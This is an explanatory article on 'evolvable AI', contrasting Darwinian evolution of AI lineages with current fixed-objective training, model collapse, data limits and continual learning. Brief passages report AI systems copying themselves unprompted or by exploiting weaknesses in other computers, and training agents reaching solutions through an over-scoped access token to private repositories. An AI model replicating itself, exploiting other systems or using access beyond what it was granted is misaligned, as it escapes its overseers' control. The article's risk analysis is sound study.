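# Evolvable AI and fixed-dataset learning: how open-ended adaptation differs from current training

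## What evolvable AI means and where the idea comes from

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), defines evolvable AI (eAI) as artificial intelligence systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. For most of today's AI models, a company instead chooses the data, the objective and the procedure for adjusting the model, runs that procedure in a few stages, and releases the result with its internals frozen. Engineers call this learning. Whether it could turn into evolution depends on how "learning" and "evolution" are defined.

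### Networks, agents and lineages

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple curve to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The weights determine what the whole function does. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next fragment of a word. Large models have many billions of weights, but a trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly.

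Training by gradient descent is the usual way to find those numbers. Developers define a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on its examples. A program then calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It moves each weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

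A simple network has one weight, w, and predicts w × x. It is trained on a single example, in which x is 2 and the right answer is 6. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2, the squared error is 16 and the slope of the error with respect to w is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step moves w to 1.8 and reduces the error to 5.76. The second moves w to 2.28 and reduces the error to about 2.07, and further steps bring w closer to 3. There is only one network throughout, and each new weight overwrites the old one.

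An agent is a model plus its scaffold, meaning the code, prompts, tools and memory that let it act as well as answer. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes the usual parts: a language model that interprets instructions and makes plans, tools such as software interfaces, standing instructions that set limits, and a memory that carries context from one interaction to the next. These parts run in a loop of planning, acting and checking the result. Two agents with identical weights but different scaffolds can therefore behave quite differently, and a developer can change an agent by rewriting its prompt or adding a tool, without any training.

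A population is a set of such systems that exist side by side. A lineage is a series of systems, each of which inherits traits from the one before it. For example, a base model might be retrained for legal work, and that version might then be retrained for tax law. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, define both terms mathematically. In their model, a lineage is a group of individuals that share one inherited behaviour in each generation, and a population consists of several lineages whose shares of the total rise and fall.

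### What evolution requires

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced evolution by natural selection to three conditions. Members of a population differ in their traits (variation). Offspring resemble their parents in those traits (heredity). Some variants leave more offspring than others (differences in fitness).

A toy case shows all three at work. A computer holds a hundred programs, half of which finish a task in one second and half in two. In each round every fast program leaves two copies and every slow one leaves one, the copies keep their parent's speed, and a random cull brings the number back to a hundred. On average the fast share climbs from 1/2 to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9. Take away any one condition and the climb stops:

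- *No variation:* all hundred programs take two seconds, and so do all their descendants.
- *No heredity:* a coin toss sets each copy's speed, whatever its parent's was, so every generation starts again at half and half.
- *No differences in reproduction:* fast and slow programs leave equally many copies, and the fast share moves only by chance, in no particular direction.

Even when all three of Lewontin's conditions hold, adaptation soon stops, because once every program is fast, selection has no differences in speed to act on. Further adaptation requires new variants, for instance from copying errors, and some of them must be improvements. Biologists call the capacity to produce such variants evolvability. Populations have it to different degrees, and a population can meet Lewontin's conditions with very little of it.

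The conditions do not include genes or cells. In *What does evolution need in order to work?*, a reading note on Christoph Adami's book *The Evolution of Biological Information*, Ali (2026) describes inheritance as essentially the copying of information, which computers also do. No particular trait makes a variant fit. *Life as a Categorical Information-Handling System* lists catalytic efficiency, locomotion, the avoidance of predators and success in attracting mates, all of which contribute to fitness only through the descendants they produce. A language model could be fit in this sense because it is cheap to run or has a permissive licence, and a more capable model could die out.

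A frozen chatbot does not evolve by this test. Its operator may run thousands of copies at once, which is reproduction with perfect heredity. Because the copies all have the same weights, though, selection among them changes nothing. But when people retrain the model, publish their versions and build on the ones they like best, the resulting population has variation, heredity and unequal reproduction, so it arguably meets Lewontin's conditions already.

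Researchers disagree about how much follows from meeting the three conditions. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that the development of AI can satisfy the minimal definition of natural selection. But they compare it to domestication, because designers with foresight do the selecting and can select for docility. The three conditions determine whether a population can adapt, but not what it will adapt to.

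### The paper that named the subject

In a 2026 Perspective, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry ask under what technical and ecological conditions AI becomes evolvable, how such systems would behave, and how anyone could govern them. "Ecological" refers to the surroundings in which copying and competition take place. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Their argument draws on existing literature, and they report no new experiment. Müller studies the evolution of viruses at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest, and Steels founded the AI laboratory of the Free University of Brussels (VUB). Szathmáry wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995) with John Maynard Smith, a book about the rare events in which the units of evolution changed, as when single cells joined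 into multicellular bodies.

The definition is broad, covering components, learning rules (the procedures by which systems improve) and conditions of use (where and how a system runs). Because it includes components, a prompt or an adapter (a small add-on set of weights that changes a model's behaviour) can evolve while the underlying model stays the same. A Chinese-language digest, Sina's *Proc. Natl. Acad. Sci* (2026), reports that the paper places evolvable AI in a sequence of three stages: intelligence by design, in which programmers wrote the rules; intelligence by learning, the present stage, in which networks are trained on masses of data; and, possibly next, intelligence by evolution.

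Much of the debate about AI risk focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the point at which AI matches or surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. Müller and colleagues' central claim is that evolvable AI "might pose risks long before it would evolve to that point", a sentence the philosopher Maarten Boudry singles out in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a news summary in The Brighter Side, puts the claim most strongly, saying that the more important milestone may be the point at which AI becomes evolvable enough to keep adding to its own complexity.

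*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives two arguments for the claim. The first draws on biology. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it alters the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread, so a replicator can exploit a far more intelligent host. The second is about resources. AI systems and people use some of the same ones, and an efficient self-replicating system will sooner or later divert what people need, even if it is neither intelligent nor hostile. *Robot Evolution*, an earlier article on the ethics of evolving physical robots, makes a point similar to the first argument, that animal-level intelligence could be enough for such machines to do significant harm, particularly if many of them cooperated.

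The biology shows that causing harm does not require great intelligence, but it is less clear that it tells us much about when AI might become dangerous. Rabies got its abilities from a very long history of selection in the wild, which no AI system has had. Boudry raises the same objection in *What Does AI Want?* about SARS-CoV-2, whose lineage had hundreds of millions of years of wild selection behind it, whereas today's AI systems have been totally domesticated. He agrees that AI replicating freely and without supervision would be a grave danger, but thinks it is further off than the paper suggests.

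In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They grant that this "is not yet a consequence of evolution", but say that it opens a way to the ecosystem scenario. A system might then become evolvable through skills it gained in ordinary training, without the long evolutionary history of a virus. This is a fair reply to Boudry, but it weakens the contrast between evolvability and intelligence that made the original claim striking. If skill at coding and deception is what enables a system to replicate with heritable variation, the thresholds for evolvability and intelligence may not be very far apart.

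Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to the same journal, condense the change of emphasis into a question: "Can this system become a lineage?" They complain that the original paper gives regulators no measurable way to answer it, and propose to look for five properties:

- the system can create new instances of itself;
- prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist from one instance to the next;
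- something varies them, such as rewriting, retraining or merging;
- some pressure, such as a benchmark, user engagement or the market, favours certain variants;
- the system has access to an environment through browsers, cloud computers or robots.

The first four are close to Lewontin's conditions applied to software, plus copying, which he could take for granted in organisms. The fifth, access to the outside, is an addition. A population can evolve without it inside a sealed computer, but access affects what the evolution could do and who could stop it.

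### Older roots

The idea is much older than its name. The English novelist Samuel Butler speculated about the evolution of machines in 1863, four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*. Working methods date from the 1960s, when John Holland at the University of Michigan began to develop what became genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions, often strings of ones and zeros. A fitness function scores each candidate, and the higher-scoring ones become parents. The program makes offspring by splicing pieces of parents together (crossover) and altering a few symbols at random (mutation). Then the cycle repeats. These algorithms don't have to follow biology closely. A researcher in the field who spoke to Rijcken found that crossover among more than two parents speeds up evolution, with the best number between two and ten.

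In the classical version, the candidates are passive, such as routes for a travelling salesman or designs for an industrial object. The same researcher considers the move from passive to active objects perhaps their most significant contribution. An AI agent is active in this sense, so breeding agents is very different from breeding delivery routes.

Genetic algorithms need only a score for each candidate, whereas gradient descent needs the slope of the loss for every weight. Genetic algorithms can therefore be used on problems where no slope exists, but they must try many candidates to get the information that one slope calculation would provide. Quanta Magazine (2019) noted that evolutionary algorithms can require more computing than deep learning, the training of many-layered networks. Evolutionary algorithms remained a minority method as deep learning became dominant.

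A second line of work, artificial life, studied evolution in computers for its own sake. Its best-known product, Tom Ray's Tierra, let self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time. In 1991 the physicist Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin published an essay, *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution*, that anticipated much of the 2026 argument. As Lo and Zhao summarise it, Farmer and Belin expected that control over the evolution of artificial organisms could pass from people to the organisms themselves. Evolution would then run far faster than in nature, because the organisms would pass on directly what they had acquired during their lives and because innovations would come from design instead of random variation. Müller and colleagues give the same two reasons and add a list of existing AI techniques that do some of these things.

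Between the two, other proposals reversed the usual order of building agents. Doya (2019), in *Toward evolutionary and developmental*, described the standard approach, in which a developer defines the problem, collects the data, designs the network and applies a learning algorithm. Doya argued instead for giving agents the capacity to survive and reproduce before giving them any particular task.

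### Learning changes a system, evolution changes which systems there are

Unlike learning, which changes one system, evolution changes which systems exist. Gradient descent took the one-weight network from w = 1 to w = 2.28, but it was still the same network. In the population of a hundred programs, no program got faster, but the slow ones became rare.

Lo and Zhao's model quantifies the second process. Suppose two lineages are the same size, and members of the first choose a certain action 80% of the time, while members of the second choose it 20% of the time. The action turns out to be the right one, and only the individuals that chose it reproduce. The first lineage then makes up 80% of the next generation, and the population's average tendency to choose the action rises from 50% to 68%. To an outside observer, the population might appear to have learned something, although neither lineage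 has changed its behaviour.

The distinction also separates evolution from self-improvement, which people often confuse. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* argues that a computer that recursively improves itself could cause problems, but that this is not a Darwinian process because the computer does not replicate.

Real systems combine learning and selection. In the simulations of *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, each agent learns during its life and inherits whether it does so alone or from others. A newborn replaces each agent that dies, with a parent drawn in proportion to fitness and a 1% chance of mutation, so selection changes which kinds of learner exist while individual agents keep learning. Population-based training, a method from 2017, does something similar with neural networks. Each network in a group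 trains by gradient descent, and at intervals the weaker ones copy the stronger ones' learned weights, with small changes to the settings that govern further training.

Continual Harness, a 2026 system that Rana and Singh describe, is closer to the boundary between learning and evolution. Its agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one uninterrupted run. These revisions count as learning as long as there is only one run. They would become a step in evolution if new agents started from the revised versions and some versions gave rise to more agents than others.

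## What is fixed when current models are trained

Fixed-dataset learning means adjusting a model's weights to do well on examples chosen before training starts. People often describe language model training this way. The description is accurate for pretraining, which uses most of the computing, but it fits reinforcement learning poorly, because there the model learns from its own attempts at tasks. In both stages, people still control the objective, the update procedure and the next training run.

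### Learning from a sample

Developers draw a sample of examples from some larger source, such as the web. They choose a loss for a single example and average it over the sample:

average loss = (1/n) × [loss(x₁; θ) + … + loss(xₙ; θ)]

Here θ stands for all the weights, n for the number of examples, and x₁ to xₙ for the examples. Gradient descent adjusts θ to lower this average. In practice, each step uses only a batch of the examples, because using all of them every time would take far too long.

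In fixed-dataset learning, none of the training examples depends on the model's weights, θ. The program may shuffle or repeat the examples, but nothing the model does affects what it will see next. A training method meets this definition if different weights halfway through training would not have changed the remaining examples.

For a language model, an example is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, give the standard loss, which in slightly simplified notation is

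L(θ) = −(1/nT) Σᵢ Σₜ log p(xᵢₜ | earlier tokens of xᵢ; θ)

There are n sequences of T tokens each, and xᵢₜ is the token at position t in sequence i. The probability the model assigns to that token, given the tokens before it, is p. The two Σ signs add up the logarithms of these probabilities over all positions and sequences, and dividing by nT gives the average per token. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the minus sign makes the loss positive, or zero if every prediction is perfect.

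Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. The three losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average is 1.39. A model that always split its probability evenly among four tokens, including the right one, would get the same average. The loss formula has no term for truth or usefulness, so a model can lower its loss by giving high probability to a false sentence that people often write.

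### A pipeline from 2026

Few developers publish their whole training pipeline. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence did so for six language models, releasing the data, the code and 380 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The team's largest model has about 375 billion weights.

*Pretraining* used the next-token loss on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. Each of the 450,000 updates averaged the loss over about 34 million tokens. The update rule was AdamW, a refinement of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight and shrinks the weights slightly at each update. The data were not entirely fixed at the start, because the team changed the mixture of sources after 7 trillion tokens. A monitoring program checked the loss every half hour and could return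 the run to an earlier checkpoint if the loss jumped. The team then continued training with the same loss on another 1.9 trillion tokens, with a higher proportion of long documents, reasoning and records of agents at work.

*Supervised fine-tuning* also trains the model to predict text, but on demonstrations, such as a request followed by a good response. Developers usually do this before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning for each domain, after which one model learns to match the resulting specialists on text that it generates itself. The K2 Team put its main round of fine-tuning last, to repair weaknesses that remained after reinforcement learning.

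*Reinforcement learning* starts from tasks and an evaluator, which is the test, reward or judge that scores the results. The K2 Team trained separate copies of its largest model in five domains, among them search, tool use and scientific reasoning. The model makes several attempts at each task, and the evaluator scores them. In the search domain, for instance, another language model checks whether the submitted answer matches a reference answer. A formula turns each score r into an advantage:

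advantage = (r − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one attempt in four succeeds, scoring 1 while the others score 0, the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The objective uses the same log-probabilities as pretraining but multiplies them by the advantage. An update therefore makes the successful attempt's tokens more likely and the failed attempts' tokens less likely.

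Developers set the tasks in advance, but the model generates the attempts as it learns. If its weights had been different halfway through training, its later attempts would have been different too, so the method does not qualify as fixed-dataset learning. It also gives developers less control over what a model encounters. The K2 Team reports that it placed a GitHub access token in its agents' training sandboxes, and that the token mistakenly gave access to the team's private repositories. Agents could find solutions to their tasks there, in files that nobody had put into a training set.

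*Training on model-made data* overlaps with the other stages. Around 10 trillion tokens of the K2 pretraining text were synthetic. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that the technical reports of several leading models, including Qwen3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2, describe synthetic data as central to reinforcement learning for agents. Text that an older model wrote before the run began is still a fixed dataset, unlike text supplied by the model in training. For example, two of the smaller K2 models tended to get stuck in loops, so the team collected examples of the looping and trained the same models to avoid it.

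The weights stop changing at *release*, although some agents keep learning by other means. *Retraining* begins the cycle again. The K2 Team says that user feedback restarts it after each release. K2-Horizon's pretraining began from fresh weights rather than those of its predecessor, K2-V2, but the team kept its approach to choosing learning rates and the design of the loss monitor.

| Stage | Examples | Tasks | Objective | Architecture and update rule | Weights |
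|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Fixed, unless people change the mixture | Fixed: predict the next token | Fixed | Fixed | Change |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Change |
| Reinforcement learning | Come from the model as it learns | Usually a fixed set | Fixed scoring and reward rules | Fixed | Change |
| Training on model-made data | Fixed if an earlier model wrote them | Usually fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Change |
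| Release | No new training examples | Users supply them | None in use | Architecture fixed, no updates | Frozen |
| Retraining | People choose again | People choose again | People choose again | People choose again | Start afresh or from an earlier model |

"Fixed" in the table means that the training run cannot change an item, though people can and often do between stages. The objective and the update rule are the most stable columns, so "fixed-objective learning" would be a better name for the pipeline than "fixed-dataset learning". *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between standard machine learning, which adjusts numbers within a fixed architecture, and a self-improving system, which has to rewrite its own operating logic or learning algorithm. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program got better with feedback on its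 play, but the way it learned never changed, and the same is true of the K2 models. Müller and colleagues' definition of evolvable AI counts learning rules among the things that can evolve, but in this pipeline only the developers can change them.

### Systems that make their own examples

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver et al., 2018) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that trained without a dataset. It started with the rules of each game and no human games to study. Its neural network takes in a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these numbers to look ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network alone would choose. When a game ends, training adjusts the network so that its outputs better match the search's choices and the game's result.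 The improved network then plays the next games.

Learning without a fixed dataset isn't necessarily evolution. AlphaZero generated its training examples by playing against itself, so they depended on its weights at the time, but the rules of the game, the scoring of wins and losses, the architecture and the update rule were fixed. Its opponent kept getting stronger, but because AlphaZero was a single network, there was no population for selection to act on.

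Absolute Zero, a 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues, lets a language model set its own tasks as well. The model alternates between inventing small programming puzzles and solving them. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing, and running the code shows whether a solution is right. The reward for inventing a puzzle is one minus the model's success rate at solving it, except that puzzles it always or never solves earn nothing. A puzzle that it solves on a quarter of its attempts earns 0.75, so training favors puzzles that are hard for the model but still solvable. Zhao and colleagues found that models trained this way outperformed comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples.

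The "zero data" in the title of their paper applies only to the reinforcement learning, because the starting point was an ordinary pretrained model. The researchers also fixed the three forms of puzzle, the programming language and both reward formulas. The model could invent harder puzzles, but it could not decide that something other than solving puzzles should count as success.

### Models that learn from their predecessors

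A series of training runs is harder to classify than a single run, because each run may use a fixed dataset while the text for the next one comes partly from models that earlier runs produced. This is already normal for anyone who trains on web text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million web pages and corrected for the errors of AI detectors. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, and that this share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year.

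Information is lost when models learn from other models' output. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of human text, and a simple model learns word frequencies by counting a sample of 1,000 words. There is a 37% chance that the word doesn't appear in the sample. If it doesn't, the model gives it a probability of zero, and later models that learn only from this model's output can never recover it. Small populations lose rare gene variants by chance in the same way, through genetic drift.

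In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues showed model collapse in language models. They fine-tuned a small model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church-building with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every round, the damage was minor. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that build up over generations: samples that are too small, models that cannot represent the true distribution, and training that fails to find the best fit. It concludes that collapse is inevitable when models are trained only on synthetic data.

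Few developers would train on synthetic data alone, however. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two ways of training each generation, either replacing the old data with synthetic data or adding synthetic data to the old. They derived exact results for linear regression, which fits a line to noisy data. With replacement, the error due to noise grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the error of the first generation. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) also finds that real data make repeated training on synthetic data more stable.

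Researchers still disagree about how much real data is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that replacing real data leads to collapse in a simple statistical model, but argues that keeping even 1% of it changes the result. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed proportions are not enough and that earlier work underestimated the amount required. Part of the dispute is over what "collapse" means. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the word for any model that does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. Under that definition, a model whose error levels off at 1.64 times the original might count as collapsed, even though its output would not degenerate into nonsense.

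Another remedy is to check the synthetic data. According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), experiments have found that a verified subset can be much better than unverified synthetic data, and in some settings better than the full human-written set. This works because the evaluator adds information the generating model lacked, such as whether a program runs. However, a narrow evaluator can do harm. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) shows that when organisations select synthetic data by comparing it only with their own limited collections, diversity shrinks from round to round.

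*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) combines the two remedies. In each round, its pipeline generates examples aimed at the current model's weaknesses, has a strong labeller supply verified answers, and adds the labelled examples to everything collected so far. It then fine-tunes the original base model on the whole collection. Only the data carry over between rounds, so errors in one model's weights don't pass directly to the next.

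The K2 models, whose training data includes 10 trillion synthetic tokens, are competitive with other open models of their size, so developers can evidently get good results with large amounts of model-made text when they control how it is produced. They have less control over text from the web. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the published remedies assume a practitioner who controls the loop, knows which model generated the text or has labels for it. Someone who downloads web text, a quarter of it synthetic, may have none of these advantages.

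*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) considers whether periodic retraining means that the data are not really fixed. Across a series of training runs, that seems right, because the models affect the world's text and that text affects the next models. But this feedback passes through people, who decide what to collect, what to filter out and when to train again.

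### Does finite data put a ceiling on ability?

Critics of fixed-dataset learning often say that it must run into a limit. Their argument has four premises:

1. A model can learn only from what its training data contain.
2. The supply of human data is finite, and developers are using it up.
3. Repeating the same data, or using a larger model on them, brings smaller and smaller gains.
4. Imitating people reproduces human abilities but cannot go far beyond them.

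If all four hold, models that learn from human data should level off at roughly human ability. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, make a version of this case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They write that the knowledge available from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*). They also say that imitation alone probably cannot achieve superhuman intelligence (quoted in onepercentrule, *DeepMind built an AI that invents*). They propose that agents learn mainly from their own experience instead.

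In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) claims more broadly that any system given a finite set of challenges, including an agent doing reinforcement learning in a fixed environment, faces a "learning wall". AlphaZero would face this wall too, although it used no human data.

#### How much human text remains

The most detailed estimate is still *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024). They put the stock of usable public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* cites the same range of dates from the 2026 AI Index, an annual report on the field. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues had expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, but they revised that forecast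 after other researchers found that carefully filtered web text works as well as books and papers, and that models can benefit from training on the same text more than once.

For comparison, four of the K2 models trained on a 22-trillion-token corpus, about 7% the size of the central estimate, and a large part of that corpus was synthetic. New text also keeps appearing. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that most developers draw on, adds 3 to 5 billion pages a month. Language models generate a growing share of those pages. Human text is finite, but it is much less certain that developers are about to run out of it.

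#### What happens when the data stop growing

Reading the same text again helps for a while. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that up to four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, after which the gains fall quickly. A widely used formula shows why a larger model can't make up the difference indefinitely:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model could avoid, because language is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate A, B, α and β from experiments. If N grows while D stays the same, the middle term shrinks towards zero and the loss levels off at E + B/Dᵝ. Using a formula of this kind with 300 trillion tokens, Villalobos and colleagues calculated that larger models would bring gains equivalent to a roughly hundredfold increase in computing before the plateau.

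Xu and colleagues found that this formula fits poorly when data are scarce, because it assumes that having little data harms models of every size equally. In their experiments, it harmed larger models more. They also found ways to get more from the same text, such as training on an additional copy of each sequence with random tokens hidden, which they estimate is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much data. Their models were small and were trained on at most 400 million unique tokens, so the exact figure may not hold for large ones. Better methods can lower the plateau in the loss without removing it.

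But a model can keep gaining ability after its loss plateaus. The loss measures how well the model predicts text like that in its dataset, and other training could still make it better at proving theorems. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) tries to state the limit more generally. It assumes that more experience never hurts an ideal learner and that performance within a fixed domain has an upper bound. It follows that performance has a ceiling that computing power alone cannot raise. The argument doesn't establish how high that ceiling is. In chess, which has fixed rules and a finite number of positions, the ceiling is perfect play, far above the level of the best human players.

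#### The evidence from mathematics

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The model's training text could not have contained the disproof, because nobody had found one before.

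In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (2026). The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A prompt does not change a model's weights, so in those cases the new mathematics came from abilities the model had when its training ended and the computing it did on the problem.

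These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest forms of the argument. In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Erden (2025) writes that no model can learn from data that do not exist in its training set, and regards this as a serious barrier to AI that expands knowledge. The statement is true almost by definition, but it doesn't imply such a barrier, because a model can learn methods from its data and combine them in ways nobody has tried, as mathematicians do. Samvelyan's thesis also said that models were still unable to make significant novel discoveries, which was a reasonable assessment in 2024 but is now out of date.

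The comparison favors Silver and Sutton, because their claim is about imitation alone. Leading models now undergo extensive reinforcement learning after pretraining, which suits mathematics unusually well because a proof checker or a known answer can be used to evaluate the output. That training may account for much of the 2026 results. Refuting Silver and Sutton would require similar results from a model trained only to imitate human text. The results are also weaker evidence about fields such as history or management, where nobody has an equally reliable evaluator.

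A version of the learning wall also remains, as the formula for advantages shows. If all the attempts at a task get the same score, comparing them provides no information, and the K2 Team discards the whole group. A model that solves every task in its collection every time therefore has nothing more to learn from that collection, however much computing power its developers have left. Developers get past this by adding harder tasks. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue attributes much of the past year's visible progress to custom tasks and environments and specially collected text. Absolute Zero automates part of that work, but only for the kinds of puzzle its designers chose.

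## Models and agents that go on learning after release

Most released models learn nothing lasting from the tasks users give them, but continual learning would change this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* defines continual learning as a setting in which a model updates its behaviour as it encounters new observations, without retraining from scratch, and usually has to retain past knowledge. It gives the example of a coding assistant that a developer trains, freezes, tests for safety and then releases. If such an assistant kept learning from its users, the safety tests would apply only to the version the developer tested, and users would soon be using a different one.

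### Context, learning and evolution

Continual learning requires something that outlasts a conversation and alters what the system does in later ones. A long context, which people sometimes mistake for continual learning, does not provide this. A model's context is the text it can take into account when it produces the next word, such as the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. If a user mentions at the start of a chat that the firm's financial year begins in April, the model can use this for the rest of the conversation because the sentence is part of every input. But the weights stay the same, and the next chat starts without the sentence. A longer context would only postpone the loss of that information.

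An agent can learn without any change to its model's weights. Anthropic's chatbot Claude seems to remember its users because it stores chat information in a separate database and looks it up when needed, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. The model stays the same, but the agent as a whole behaves differently, so it is the agent that has learned.

Continual learning is what biologists call lifetime learning, in which an individual changes through experience. It is not evolution, because one assistant could go on learning for decades without any change in which assistants exist.

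### Why a network cannot simply keep training

The obvious way to make a model keep learning after release is to keep running gradient descent. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroys the ability to do old ones. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, trace it to the loss function. Because the loss is an average over the dataset, training produces weights that are a compromise between all the tasks in it. If the network then trains on a new task alone, the loss contains no examples of the old tasks, so nothing prevents updates from ruining its performance on them.

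A network with two weights can show this. It computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 1. In the old task, the input is (1, 1) and the correct output is 2, which the network already produces. In the new task, the input is (1, 0) and the correct output is 3. Because the second input is zero, w₂ doesn't affect the new error, so gradient descent raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The network now solves the new task but outputs 4 on the old one. Training on both examples together would have produced weights of 3 and −1, which solve both tasks.

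A network can forget an old task when it learns a new one, even if it has room for both. Mixing old examples into the new training, a method called replay, prevents much of this forgetting, but Erden and Faltings argue that storing and replaying old examples becomes impractical over an agent's long lifetime. Other remedies work only if the system can tell where one task ends and the next begins, which is rarely clear outside the laboratory.

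Partial remedies can still be useful. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. The machines generated too much data for the company to store it all and retrain repeatedly. The continual methods reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

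The other obstacle is loss of plasticity, which means that after enough training, a network gets worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) using ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They paired its 1,000 classes to make a long sequence of two-way choices, such as cats against houses and then stop signs against school buses. For each pair, the network trained on 1,200 images for 250 passes and then classified 200 new ones. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so any decline in accuracy had to come from the network.

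Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early pairs. By the 2,000th pair they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can only add up weighted inputs, and at some settings they did worse. Performance also declined in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-like robot learning to walk improved for about 3 million time steps and then got worse, even though the floor and the goal stayed the same. After 20 million steps it was failing in every episode.

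Many units in these networks had gone dormant, hardly ever responding to anything, and others had become too similar to one another. The random weights at the start of training make the units different, but standard methods gradually lose that variety as training continues and do not restore it.

### Resetting the units that contribute least

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding a little of the initial randomness during training. After each ordinary gradient step, the algorithm does the following in every hidden layer:

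1. It updates a score for each unit. The new score is 0.99 times the old score plus 0.01 times the unit's current contribution, which is the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. It exempts units that are too young to judge, for instance those with fewer than 1,000 updates since their last reset.
3. It adds a tiny fraction of the number of remaining units to a running count. When the count passes one, it picks the unit with the lowest score and takes one off the count.
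4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit has no effect on the output until training gives it one.
5. It sets the unit's score and age back to zero.

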